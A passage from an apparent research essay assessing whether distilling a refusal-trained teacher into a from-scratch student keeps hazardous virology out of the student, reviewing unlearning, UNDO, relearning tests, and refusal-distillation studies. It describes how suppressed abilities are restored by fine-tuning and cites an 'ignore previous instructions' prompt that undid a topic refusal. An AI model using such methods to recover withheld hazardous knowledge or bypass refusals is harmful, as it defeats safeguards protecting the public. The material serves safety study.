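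Even text the teacher writes itself can turn hazardous partway through. A reply to a harmless question about the history of vaccines can drift into laboratory detail several paragraphs in, past the point where the teacher would normally refuse. Screening the prompts won't catch this, so the developer has to check each output in full. The developer can also add training examples in which the teacher starts an answer and breaks off when the subject becomes hazardous. Any text with even one hazardous passage can be discarded with little loss, because the teacher can always write another.

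## What distillation passes from teacher to student

Whether a refusing teacher prevents its student from learning virology depends on what the student trains on. Developers use several forms of distillation, and in some the teacher never receives a prompt it could refuse. The forms also differ in cost and in how much general ability they transfer to the student, which matters for the third premise.

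### Text written by the teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers prompts and the student trains on the answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy the developer used for refusal fine-tuning, with the teacher's reply as the target. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this works without the teacher's probabilities, so anyone who can read a model's replies can train on them.

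Text records only one token per position. If the teacher gives two words almost the same probability, the student sees only the one the teacher wrote and learns nothing about the other from that example. Song and Zheng also cite work showing that a student can closely copy the style of a teacher's answers and still lack the teacher's competence. A developer who relies on text therefore needs a lot of it, from a wide range of prompts.

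### The teacher's probabilities

The other main form uses soft labels. At each position the teacher gives every token *a* in the vocabulary a probability q(a), and the student gives it a probability p(a). Training reduces the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q(a) ln [q(a) ÷ p(a)].

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and equals zero when the two distributions match. Each term is weighted by q(a), so the student is penalized most for giving a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that this pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might plausibly write, which may cause a small student to spread its probabilities too thinly.

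As an example, take the sentence "Stir the sauce until it" and suppose that the vocabulary has only four words.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the divergence | Teacher at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thickens | 70% | 40% | 0.39 | 49% |
| boils | 20% | 30% | −0.08 | 26% |
| cools | 8% | 20% | −0.07 | 17% |
| sings | 2% | 10% | −0.03 | 8% |

The divergence is about 0.21, and the student can reduce it mainly by giving "thickens" more probability. If the student trained on the teacher's text instead, the next word would usually be "thickens", for a loss of −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, and would be "sings" once in fifty samples. Over many samples the average loss would approach 1.06, which is the divergence of 0.21 plus 0.85 for the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student can't change. Both methods train the student towards the same probabilities, but soft labels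 provide them in one pass, while text would take many samples.

The last column shows the effect of temperature. A model first computes a raw score z(a), called a logit, for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(z(a) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_b exp(z(b) ÷ τ).

The temperature τ is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks unlikely words, but this doesn't seem to help much with language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students.

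Soft labels take up a lot of storage because a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a study of distillation during continued pretraining, keeps only the *k* largest logits at each position. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) reduces the number to 12, where an earlier method would have needed 6,400 for Llama 3. Compression on this scale wouldn't keep virology out of the student, since a dozen well-chosen tokens will usually include the right next word of a technical article.

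### Text written by the student

In on-policy distillation, the student answers the prompt and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position of the student's answer. This shows the student how to continue after its own mistakes, which other forms of distillation never do. Without this, one mistake leads to text unlike anything in the training material, where the student is more likely to make another. In the worst case Song and Zheng describe, a small error rate ε at each step can make the total error over T steps grow in proportion to εT², so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

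*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the usual objective as the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which swaps the two distributions in the formula. It penalises the student for writing things to which the teacher assigns low probability, but adds little penalty for good options that the student never produces. In the sauce example it is 0.24, and the largest contributions come from "cools" and "sings", to which the student assigns too much probability.

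Song and Zheng say on-policy distillation is spreading through language model training, so a developer would probably consider it for the later stages. It can't be the first stage for a student with random parameters, because the student would write gibberish for the teacher to grade. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) avoids on-policy distillation partly because generating new text at every step would take much more compute.

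### When the teacher has a chance to refuse

Suppose a developer trains a teacher to refuse questions about cooking. When a user asks how to make a soufflé, the teacher declines, and the student is trained on a refusal instead of a recipe. The developer then gives the same teacher a page from a cookbook and records its prediction for each word. The page contains no question to refuse, so after "beat the egg whites until they form stiff", the teacher still gives most of its probability to "peaks". A student that learns to match such predictions learns some cooking.

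| Who writes the text | What the student matches | What happens on a hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, answering prompts | the text, with or without soft labels | a refusal takes the place of the answer |
| People, in existing documents | the teacher's soft labels | the teacher may never refuse, and its predictions reflect what it knows |
| The student, answering prompts | the teacher's soft labels on that answer | the teacher favours a refusal at the start, but may help to continue an answer already under way |

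This is why Roger suggested that the teacher should write the text itself. He added that a developer wouldn't normally train refusal into a base model, which has had only its first training on text. He offered all this as a judgement, without an experiment to support it.

Mistral's *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for Roger's view. It compared a base model with its post-trained versions, which had been trained to follow instructions or to reason, as teachers for a student with 3 billion parameters. Each teacher scored pretraining data. The post-trained teachers made the student much better at maths and programming, but the choice of teacher had a negligible effect on its knowledge. Training a teacher to behave like an assistant thus had little effect on the facts it passed on through documents. This is weak evidence about refusal, because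 the post-training was not meant to withhold a subject, and the student had already inherited many facts from its parent model.

When the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, some of the teacher's hazardous knowledge can still reach the student. If the student starts to answer a hazardous question, the teacher has to score the words that follow, past the point where a shallow refusal takes effect. A student that knows nothing about the subject would rarely get far with an answer. Song and Zheng explain that when the teacher scores only the token the student wrote, training does little to directly reinforce a better token that the student hardly ever considers. But if the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, it learns from the better token's probability anyway. A cautious developer would leave hazardous prompts out of this stage.

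Existing documents can also teach the student directly. Many developers train on a mixture of two losses:

L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_KL,

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of the document, L_KL is the divergence from the teacher, and α sets the balance. Whenever α is below 1, a virology paper in the collection teaches the student virology, whatever the teacher does. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, generally got better students from a mixture than from the teacher's signal alone. Busbridge and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, and Mistral did better with the divergence alone. So a developer can probably set α to 1 at little cost, though this does nothing about the knowledge in the teacher's own predictions.

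Refusal works best when the teacher writes the text, but Busbridge et al., Lu et al. and the Mistral team all measured general ability in students that learned from existing documents. Those documents cover a vast number of obscure subjects without extra work from the developer. A teacher writes only about the subjects in its prompts, so the developer has to write prompts or generate them from a broad list of topics, and any subject left out may be missing from the student's knowledge.

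One compromise is to let the teacher score existing documents about programming, history or law, but to train the student only on text the teacher wrote for biology and medicine. Another option is on-policy distillation with several teachers, where a routing function sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject. The developer could send biology to the refusing teacher and mathematics to the original model, which would also keep unnecessary refusals out of mathematics. Either way, the developer needs a classifier to sort the material, and any virology it misclassifies would reach the student without a refusal.

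### What the student knows before it starts

A student that starts from random parameters has no knowledge of virology, but the developer must also pay to teach it grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. Nearly all well-documented distilled open models avoid this expense by starting from a model that already has broad general knowledge.

Mistral pruned Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion by removing the layers that changed their input least, compressing the internal activations, and dropping the least active parts of what remained. It then trained the smaller model to match the original's probabilities, and repeated the process to produce models with 8 billion and then 3 billion parameters. Pruning is meant to keep as much of the original model as possible. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for pruning and distilling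 a larger model, which is that the small one should retain its knowledge.

Other developers do much the same. The student in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a Polish-language model, starts from the weights left after its teacher was pruned. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small models represent truth, Meta pruned Llama 3.1 to make the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, then trained them by distillation. The same study mentions that Google trained two sizes of Gemma 2 on a larger teacher's predictions. Gemma 2 is closer to the proposal because Google used those predictions in pretraining.

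A pruned student would defeat the purpose of the proposal. It starts with weights that encode virology, and distilling from a teacher that refuses would at best train it not to answer, because Lee and colleagues found that students starting from a knowledgeable model quickly relearn what they seem to have lost. An ordinary pretrained base model has the same flaw, even if it isn't related to the teacher.

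The developer could also start from a base model trained on filtered data, like EleutherAI's. Such a model already has grammar and general knowledge, so distillation only has to add the reasoning, programming and other skills that make the teacher better. It is close to the less knowledgeable starting model that Greenblatt suggested for Redwood Research. Distillation also takes the least compute in the later stages of training. A filtered model looks like the most practical starting point, but how little virology the student knows would then depend on the filter, and the teacher's refusals would serve only to avoid putting that knowledge back.

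### How much ability comes through

Mistral tested the 24-billion-parameter teacher and its three students on the same benchmarks, providing the best recent figures on what a model retains when it is made smaller.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Teacher, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
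| NaturalQS | factual questions | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP | short programs | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter student is nearly as good as its teacher on most of these tests. The smallest keeps about 87% of the teacher's MMLU score but only 75% of its TriviaQA score and 64% of its NaturalQS score. Guessing accounts for part of the difference, since MMLU questions have four options. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn from both MMLU scores lowers the 87% to about 82%, which is still higher than on either test of facts. All three students beat the teacher at mathematics, so copying this version of the teacher can't fully explain their performance, and the training data probably contributed.

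Mistral trained these models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while the competing Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families used 15 trillion and 36 trillion. The saving depends on pruning, which lets the student keep part of the teacher's weights. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* reports an even larger saving for the method it follows, which needs less than 3% of the original pretraining data, but that method also relies on pruning. We can't expect the same saving for a student trained from scratch.

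Results for students trained from scratch are more modest. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers in turn. The best teacher raised average accuracy on fifteen benchmarks by 4.3% relative to ordinary training on the same amount of text. The ordinary student averaged about 40%, so the gain was less than two percentage points. This is mildly encouraging for the third premise, because learning from a teacher did not reduce the student's accuracy. However, the student was tiny by current standards, it also saw the raw documents, and none of the teachers had learned to refuse anything.

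Accuracy also improved most with a weaker teacher, which was the same size as the student and had trained on 300 billion tokens. A teacher with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training gave a gain of only 2.8%. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a small student to reproduce, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Mistral saw the same effect in pretraining, where Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, although Medium 3 was the better teacher in post-training.

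The capacity gap matters because the proposal starts with the developer's most capable model, which may be a poor teacher for a small, untrained student. The developer could first distil the large model into a medium-sized one and use that as the teacher, but hazardous answers and unnecessary refusals from the first round would then carry over into the second.

### What it costs

Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for the compute. When the teacher already exists, it reduces to

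compute ≈ 3 F(N_S) D + F(N_T) D,

where N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D is the number of training tokens, and F(N) is the number of operations that a model of size N needs to process one token. A common approximation is F(N) ≈ 2N, although Busbridge and colleagues warn that it is inaccurate for small models with long inputs. The student's term has a factor of three because training involves working backwards through the model to adjust its parameters as well as running it forwards.

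Training a student with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, and running a teacher with 100 billion parameters on the same tokens takes about 2 × 10²³. Together they take more than four times the compute of ordinary training on the same text. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the student learns as much as it would from more than four times as many tokens of ordinary text. The developer can reduce the compute per student by saving the teacher's outputs and reusing them for several students. If the teacher writes the text, the number of operations is similar, but the hardware runs less efficiently because the teacher has to produce its tokens one after another. Generating outputs that the developer later discards takes additional compute.

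Busbridge and colleagues trained models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. They also found that it isn't worth training a teacher just to produce one student. A company that already sells access to a large model has a teacher, but it may still train the student past the point where ordinary training catches up, because small open models usually train on far more text than is efficient for their size.

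Greenblatt says in a footnote that he isn't very confident that distillation takes much less compute than the original pretraining when the student starts from scratch. By the formula above, training a student as large as its teacher takes a third more compute per token than ordinary training. To match GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the compute, as in his example, the student would have to learn from only 15% as many tokens. Greenblatt expects bigger savings if the developer wants only some of the teacher's abilities. This proposal would benefit less from that than a narrow model would, because it gives up one part of biology and tries to keep everything else.

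In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues tested small models trained on language or arithmetic. The strongest setting of their method took 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain on perfectly filtered data. When they moved to Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP benchmark, they had the compute to distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training had used. The student scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, which they attribute to the short training. A company could afford much more distillation, but the result shows that general ability can fall when a developer does too little.

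### What a smaller student loses in biology

Shrinking a model isn't enough to make it do badly on niche laboratory questions like the VCT's. Small models do lose obscure facts before they lose general skills, but Muse Glimmer, though smaller than its teacher, still beat the median expert on the VCT's companion test.

Shrinking a model also removes facts whether or not they are dangerous. A student that forgets niche virology will also forget rare genetic disorders, unusual drug interactions and the biology of little-studied organisms. These losses may well matter more to doctors and researchers than to the average user. The teacher's refusals don't cause them, since any model of the same size would have similar gaps.

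The techniques that BioTIER's rule withholds from the general public are also used outside the study of dangerous viruses. Gene therapy uses modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and many vaccines rely on similar methods. A student whose training included no laboratory virology will probably be weaker in these fields too, even if the teacher answers every question about them that it should.

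General benchmarks are bad at detecting this. MMLU covers 57 subjects, one of which is virology. A 40-point drop in a student's virology score alone would lower its average across subjects by only 0.7 points, less than the difference between Mistral's teacher and its largest student. The developer could get a clearer answer by training two students of the same size on the same prompts, one from the refusing teacher and one from the same teacher before refusal training, and comparing their scores in each subject. Any gap in immunology, medicine or genetics would then be due to the refusals. The second student would have learned the hazardous material, so the developer would have to keep that student private, and running the comparison at full scale would roughly double the cost of training.

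## Experiments with teachers whose abilities were suppressed

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* provides the best evidence that a student model learns only the abilities its teacher displays. Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability in a teacher, trained a new model on the teacher's predictions, and then tried to restore the ability in the new model. They used unlearning to suppress the ability and did not train the teachers to refuse, so the results are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

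### Copying a model that never had the ability

Most unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Lee and colleagues first asked what would happen if a method did this perfectly. In each of two settings, they trained two models of the same design. The reference model learned from all the data, while the oracle learned from the data without the forget set, as it would after perfect data filtering.

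| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Ability to keep | English | addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | multiplication and division |
| Reference model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | about 100 million tokens of arithmetic and English |
| Measure | loss on unseen text | accuracy on unseen problems |
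| Relearning test | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities. One started as a copy of the reference model, so it could already do Korean or multiplication tasks, and the other started from random parameters. Both learned to produce almost the same outputs as the oracle, so anyone who tested them with questions would have concluded that neither had the ability.

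In the relearning test, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates, and judged each model by the rate that restored the ability fastest. The student that started with the knowledge relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialised student took about as long as the oracle.

Since the two students gave the same answers, the difference must come from their weights. Training the knowledgeable student to act ignorant left most of what it needed for Korean or multiplication in place. This is the strongest reason for the proposal to require random initialisation. The result also means that VCT or WMDP-Bio scores can't show that a student will be slow to relearn virology, so a developer has to run a relearning test too.

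Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion mathematically in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They show that a network's weights can be rewritten so that it computes exactly the same function but learns at a different speed. They also construct a model that contains no information about the removed ability, by two formal measures, and recovers it in a single training step. Ordinary distillation is unlikely to produce such a contrived model, but the example shows that removing information about an ability doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

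Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, said in the online discussion that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division during the test, although it had never trained on either. A student that matches the oracle is therefore as hard to retrain as a model that never trained on the subject, which may not be very hard.

### Copying a suppressed teacher

A developer with an oracle could simply publish it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a teacher that a developer could realistically have, the reference model after unlearning. They used the three unlearning methods described earlier, GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU.

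The methods affected the teacher's English and Korean differently. The reference model had a loss of 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. MaxEnt raised the Korean loss to 12.38 and the English loss only to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45, so the MaxEnt teacher's predictions on Korean were almost uniform. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss above 30 at every learning rate, which means that it gave the correct token far less probability than a random guess would, while its English loss rose by at most 0.14. RMU did more damage to English, raising the loss by at least 0.5 at every learning rate.

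In arithmetic, MaxEnt again left a better teacher than RMU.

| Arithmetic teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After MaxEnt | 80% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

Lee and colleagues distilled each teacher into a randomly initialised student of the same size, using the reference model's training text. This text still included Korean documents and multiplication problems, but the student's targets were the teacher's predictions, which unlearning had degraded.

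With all three methods and in both settings, the student relearned the missing ability more slowly than its teacher. Some students were nearly as slow as the model trained on filtered data. This is good evidence for the second premise. Each teacher relearned quickly, which shows that it still had most of what it needed for the ability, but little of that reached the student.

Of the six students, the one distilled from the RMU arithmetic teacher resisted relearning the least, although it still relearned more slowly than its teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a worse trade-off between keeping wanted abilities and losing unwanted ones. The RMU teacher still solved about five times as many multiplication and division problems as the MaxEnt teacher. Its output probabilities may also have contained more of the ability than its accuracy indicates.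 If a teacher gives the right product a little more probability than most other numbers, a student can learn from that even when the teacher's first choice is wrong.

A teacher that refuses unreliably could cause a similar problem, since the hazardous answers it gives would go into the student's training data. But this evidence comes from one comparison between two arithmetic teachers, so a developer can't use it to determine what refusal rate is good enough.

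The models were also extremely weak. A loss of 4.94 means the reference model typically gave the correct English token a probability of about 0.7%. Such a model has learned common words and some grammar, but it can't reason from one fact to another. The experiment therefore can't show whether a capable student would work out what its teacher withheld.

### Two failures with children's stories

The team has also described preliminary experiments, outside the paper, in which distillation failed to keep a suppressed ability out of the student. The models trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. In one experiment, the researchers used unlearning to suppress a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled the teacher into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning the ability, which they say wouldn't have happened if they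 had filtered the data instead.

Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, described in the online discussion another experiment in which the researchers removed the forget set from the distillation text instead of relying on unlearning to change the teacher's predictions. This worked for English and Korean. With the stories, however, the student did well on the forget set despite never training on it. Foote's explanation is that the forgotten and retained stories had similar contexts, so the student could recover the forgotten ones from the teacher's predictions on the retained ones.

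The second of these resembles the proposal more closely than anything in the paper does, because a refusing teacher also keeps its knowledge, and its refusals work by keeping hazardous text from the student. Virology has far more in common with the rest of biology than Korean has with English, so the result for stories may be the better guide.

This result supports only limited conclusions because the team gave no figures, the models were tiny, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities on existing text. Text written by the teacher carries less information per token than those probabilities do, so each example should pass on less of the suppressed ability.

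### UNDO: damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random parameters takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues developed a method that takes less, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer suppresses an ability in a model, damages the weights of a copy of that model, and repairs the copy by distilling the suppressed model into it. The repair is meant to restore everything the suppressed model can still do without bringing back the suppressed ability.

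The damage follows the formula

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed is the weights after unlearning and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old weights to give up, while β sets the size of the noise. When α is 0, the copy is undamaged. When α and β are both 1, nothing of the old weights remains and the student starts from random initialisation.

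For example, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a damaged weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only 0.012. Lee and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in most of the small experiments. When they varied both settings, α affected relearning much more than β did.

They tested eleven values of α between 0.1 and 0.8, starting from the MaxEnt teachers. Distillation continued until the student had at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained ability, or until it had gone through the pretraining data once. They scored each student with

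robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where each P is a model's performance on the forgotten ability after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO did no better than unlearning alone, and 1 means that it did as well as data filtering. Suppose that after relearning, the unlearned model solves 80% of multiplication problems, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO student 65%. The student's robustness is then (65 − 80) ÷ (50 − 80), or 0.5.

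Students that were damaged more became more robust but took longer to repair. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 to help meaningfully. Repairing a student damaged at an α of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic.

At its strongest setting, which took the 60–80% of compute mentioned earlier, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps for this comparison, but each distillation step also involves running the teacher. By Busbridge and colleagues' formula, this adds about a third to the work when teacher and student are the same size. If each step covers the same amount of text, 60–80% of the steps takes 80–107% of the operations needed for retraining.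 The saving could therefore be small or disappear, unless the developer has stored the teacher's outputs from an earlier run.

UNDO's reduction in labelling is clearer. Perfect filtering requires labelling every document in the training data, while UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data, to make up the forget and retain sets. The rest could be used for distillation without labels. Researchers disagree about whether this justifies the compute needed for distillation, since a developer can also train a classifier on a small labelled sample and use it to filter the rest.

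UNDO also did better than three other methods in the language and arithmetic settings. Two of them, SAM and RepNoise, are designed to make unlearning resist further training. The third, UNDIAL, uses distillation but doesn't damage the weights first. SAM and RepNoise often did well at first but got much worse over 500 steps of relearning, while UNDO's results stayed fairly close to those of data filtering.

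### The test on hazardous knowledge

Korean and multiplication are convenient subjects because researchers can separate them cleanly from other abilities. For a test closer to the real problem, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, Google's open-weight model with about two billion parameters, and used WMDP to measure its knowledge of biology and cybersecurity.

Unlearning was harder here, especially in biology. WMDP's forget and retain documents differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model can lower its training loss by using these other differences to tell the documents apart, without losing the knowledge that the benchmark tests. They had another model turn the documents into questions and answers in a uniform style, so that the subject matter became the main difference. A developer training a teacher to refuse faces much the same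 problem when assembling prompts to refuse and prompts to answer.

They then ran UNDO with α at 0.25 and β at 0. Setting β to 0 removes the noise, so the student started as the suppressed model with every weight multiplied by 0.75. After distillation, they tried to restore the knowledge in seven ways and judged each suppression method by its worst result. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity.

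The tradeoff was the 4.88% drop in MMLU already noted. Other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it showed in the small experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, which used only 300 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. More damage would have made the student more robust, but it could not have recovered from that damage with so little training.

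| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At an α of 0.6, the student did no better than guessing. In the small experiments, repairing that much damage took at least 20% of the pretraining data. For Gemma, that would be 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. The team's explanation is plausible, and a large company could test it. Until somebody does, the results on hazardous knowledge are considerably weaker than the paper's title suggests.

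### Experiments with refusing teachers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment involving refusals, reported in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They wanted to make open-weight models better at refusing harmful requests in many languages. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model that rarely gives unsafe answers.

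The researchers gave the teacher, o1-mini, about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and recorded its replies. They then fine-tuned three open-weight students on those replies, using LoRA adapters with about 0.5% as many parameters as each model. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including six languages that were not in the training data. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the prompts.

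| Student | Unsafe replies before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe by this measure. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, the changes for Gemma and Qwen were statistically significant, but the change for Llama was not. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA did not cause Gemma's increase. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by between 0.85 and 8.43 percentage points.

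The teacher's replies explain part of this. Another model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without becoming harmful. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary replies from the training data, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been originally, and Gemma's safety declined less than half as much. They also suspect that the students amplified the teacher's occasional failures and forgot some of their earlier safety training. All three students lost about 5 to 8 percentage points on a school mathematics test, and removing the boundary replies mostly didn't prevent this. That fits the idea that narrow fine-tuning made them forget things.

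This is a reason for caution about using a teacher's refusals as training examples, but it is little evidence about withholding knowledge. The students were pretrained models that could already answer many of the harmful prompts. A reply counted as unsafe if the student revealed or did something it shouldn't, whether or not it had learned anything from the teacher. A randomly initialised student has no earlier safety training to forget, and it would see refusals mixed with a huge number of ordinary answers. If it still failed to refuse a virology question, the developer hopes it would have little knowledge to reveal.

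A developer that keeps refusals in the training material would therefore do better to keep them short and plain. Careful partial answers are also a poor choice for this proposal because they can contain some of the knowledge the developer wants to leave out.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular trigger, such as a certain combination of common words, and to answer other requests normally. The teachers refused 99–100% of requests containing the most effective trigger. The researchers then distilled these teachers into pretrained students without showing the students any examples of the triggered refusal.

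Students that trained on the teacher's text refused at most 3% of the triggered requests, while students that matched the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. A student can thus learn to refuse from soft labels even when the training material contains no refusals, but it hardly learns this from text alone. A developer that discards all the teacher's refusals and trains only on text should therefore expect a student that doesn't refuse and whose safety depends entirely on what it doesn't know.

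Mansurov and colleagues also tested teachers that had trained on the questions of a science benchmark. Students trained on these teachers' replies to unrelated instructions improved on that benchmark by nearly five percentage points on average. In this set-up, the students picked up some knowledge and almost no refusal from the text, which is the opposite of what the proposal needs. However, the students were pretrained models from the same families as their teachers, and the benchmark has only 198 questions, so five points is about ten questions.

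*DUET* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for distilled refusals. Its teacher is an ordinary model instructed to avoid the subject of Harry Potter, and its student learns to avoid it without the instruction. On 500 questions, the instruction alone cut the model's score from about 40 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore previous instructions brought the score back to 37.6. The distilled student's score stayed low. However, the student started as a pretrained model, and resisting a prompt is much easier than resisting further training.

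### The distance from the proposal

None of these experiments uses a refusing teacher to train a smaller student from scratch. The table compares the main ones with the proposal.

| | Korean and arithmetic | WMDP | Multilingual refusals | The proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's preparation | unlearning | unlearning | general safety training | refusal fine-tuning |
| Student's starting weights | random, or damaged in UNDO | the teacher's, shrunk by a quarter | pretrained | random |
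| Student's size | same as the teacher | same as the teacher | 2 to 8 billion parameters in the main tests | smaller than the teacher |
| Training material | existing text with the teacher's probabilities | existing text with the teacher's probabilities | text written by the teacher | mostly text written by the teacher |
| Main test | relearning | relearning | unsafe replies | both |

The most important difference from Lee's experiments is probably how the teacher was prepared. An unlearned teacher makes bad predictions on text about the forbidden subject, and Lee's students learned to copy them. A refusing teacher's predictions stay accurate after the opening of a reply. But its refusals keep hazardous text out of the training data altogether. A student that is never trained on a virology protocol is in some ways closer to the oracle than to a student trained on thousands of pages of Korean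 with inaccurate targets.

Refusal and unlearning can overlap. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes unlearning methods that train a model to prefer a rejection on the forget set, and one, ELM, that makes it imitate a model told to answer "as a novice in bioweapons". Distilling a teacher trained in one of these ways would be a useful step towards the proposal, since Lee and colleagues tested only GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU.

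The effect of the difference in size is harder to judge, because a smaller student has to compress what it learns, and nobody knows whether that makes a missing subject easier or harder to add later.

The abilities suppressed in these experiments also differ from hazardous virology. Korean made up half of the reference model's training data, and a model can recognize it from the alphabet alone. Multiplication is a better comparison because it is closely related to addition, and distillation still slowed the relearning of multiplication. But Korean and multiplication are both broad skills that a model learns from many similar examples, while hazardous virology is a small part of a large science, and much of it consists of particular facts and practical tricks.

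No independent replication of the distillation results seems to have appeared, and the recent work that cites them mostly tests something else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compare several ways of keeping medical knowledge out of models with up to a billion parameters, but they don't test UNDO or distilled students. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with a billion parameters, then trained it on medical research papers. After only about 100,000 tokens, it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting text well requires much less than practical skill, but the result suggests that a student could be as robust as a filtered model and still relearn some things quickly.

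There also seems to be no published test of the proposal itself, though a small one looks feasible because the ETH Zurich group has already released models that refuse biology questions. A researcher could have one of these models and its original version answer the same varied prompts, then train a small student from random parameters on each set of answers. A third student would train on the original model's answers with all the biology filtered out. If the premise holds, the refusing teacher's student should know much less biology than the original model's student, and should relearn it about as slowly as the third student. The students would need far more text than Lee's models had, because ignorance of biology is only informative in a model that can answer other questions reasonably well.

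## How hazardous knowledge could still reach the student

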